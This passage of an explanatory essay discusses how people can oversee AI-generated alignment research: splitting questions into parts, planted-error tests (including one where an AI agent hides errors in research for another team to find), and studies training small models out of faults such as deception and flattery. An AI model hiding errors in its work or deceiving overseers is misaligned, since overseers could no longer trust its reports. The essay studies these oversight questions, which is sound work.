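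Experts disagree on some sub-questions because they are matters of judgement. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding how relevant an experiment on one AI system is to the safety of another. In the stroke trial, experts may also disagree on whether existing treatments are "unsatisfactory". A planted-error test covers only the clearer cases, because experts must agree on what would be wrong before anyone can plant an error. For the rest, the overseer can give the same sub-question to several pairs of specialists and report how often the pairs agree.

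### What the argument leaves standing

Bowkis and colleagues say decomposition is "still useful" as long as people can judge each part more reliably than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment research. An overseer can test this for her own questions by giving one group the complete answers and another group the parts, with the same planted errors. Decomposition helps only if the second group's final verdicts are better, because many fairly easy parts can still add up to a less reliable judgement. Bowkis and colleagues also propose a more demanding planted-error test, in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a body of research and another team tries to find them with AI help.

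Some critics think the main danger is wasted work rather than false confidence. If people know that some AI-generated research is faulty but can't tell which, they will give all of it less weight. That would protect a cautious overseer, but a panel that catches all 60 planted errors in a test may think it no longer needs to be cautious.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, show that AI agents can do useful alignment research when a benchmark, rather than a person's opinion, measures success. Their agents looked for ways to train small language models out of ten faults, such as deception and flattery. For all ten, the top-ranked method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Bowkis and colleagues' argument concerns work that is harder to measure, so these results don't refute it. In another version of the study,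 *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the researchers acknowledge that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

In the earlier paper *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith (2025) is more hopeful about some of this harder work, because he argues that much alignment research looks like ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues agree that science has generally progressed, but they credit repeated testing, which exposes mistakes over time. They think alignment research can't rely on this, because a mistaken safety estimate could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. A hospital is better placed on medical questions, since the committee that monitors a trial's data can stop the trial if patients do badly. But the committee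 won't learn from those data that the hospital could have asked relatives for consent.
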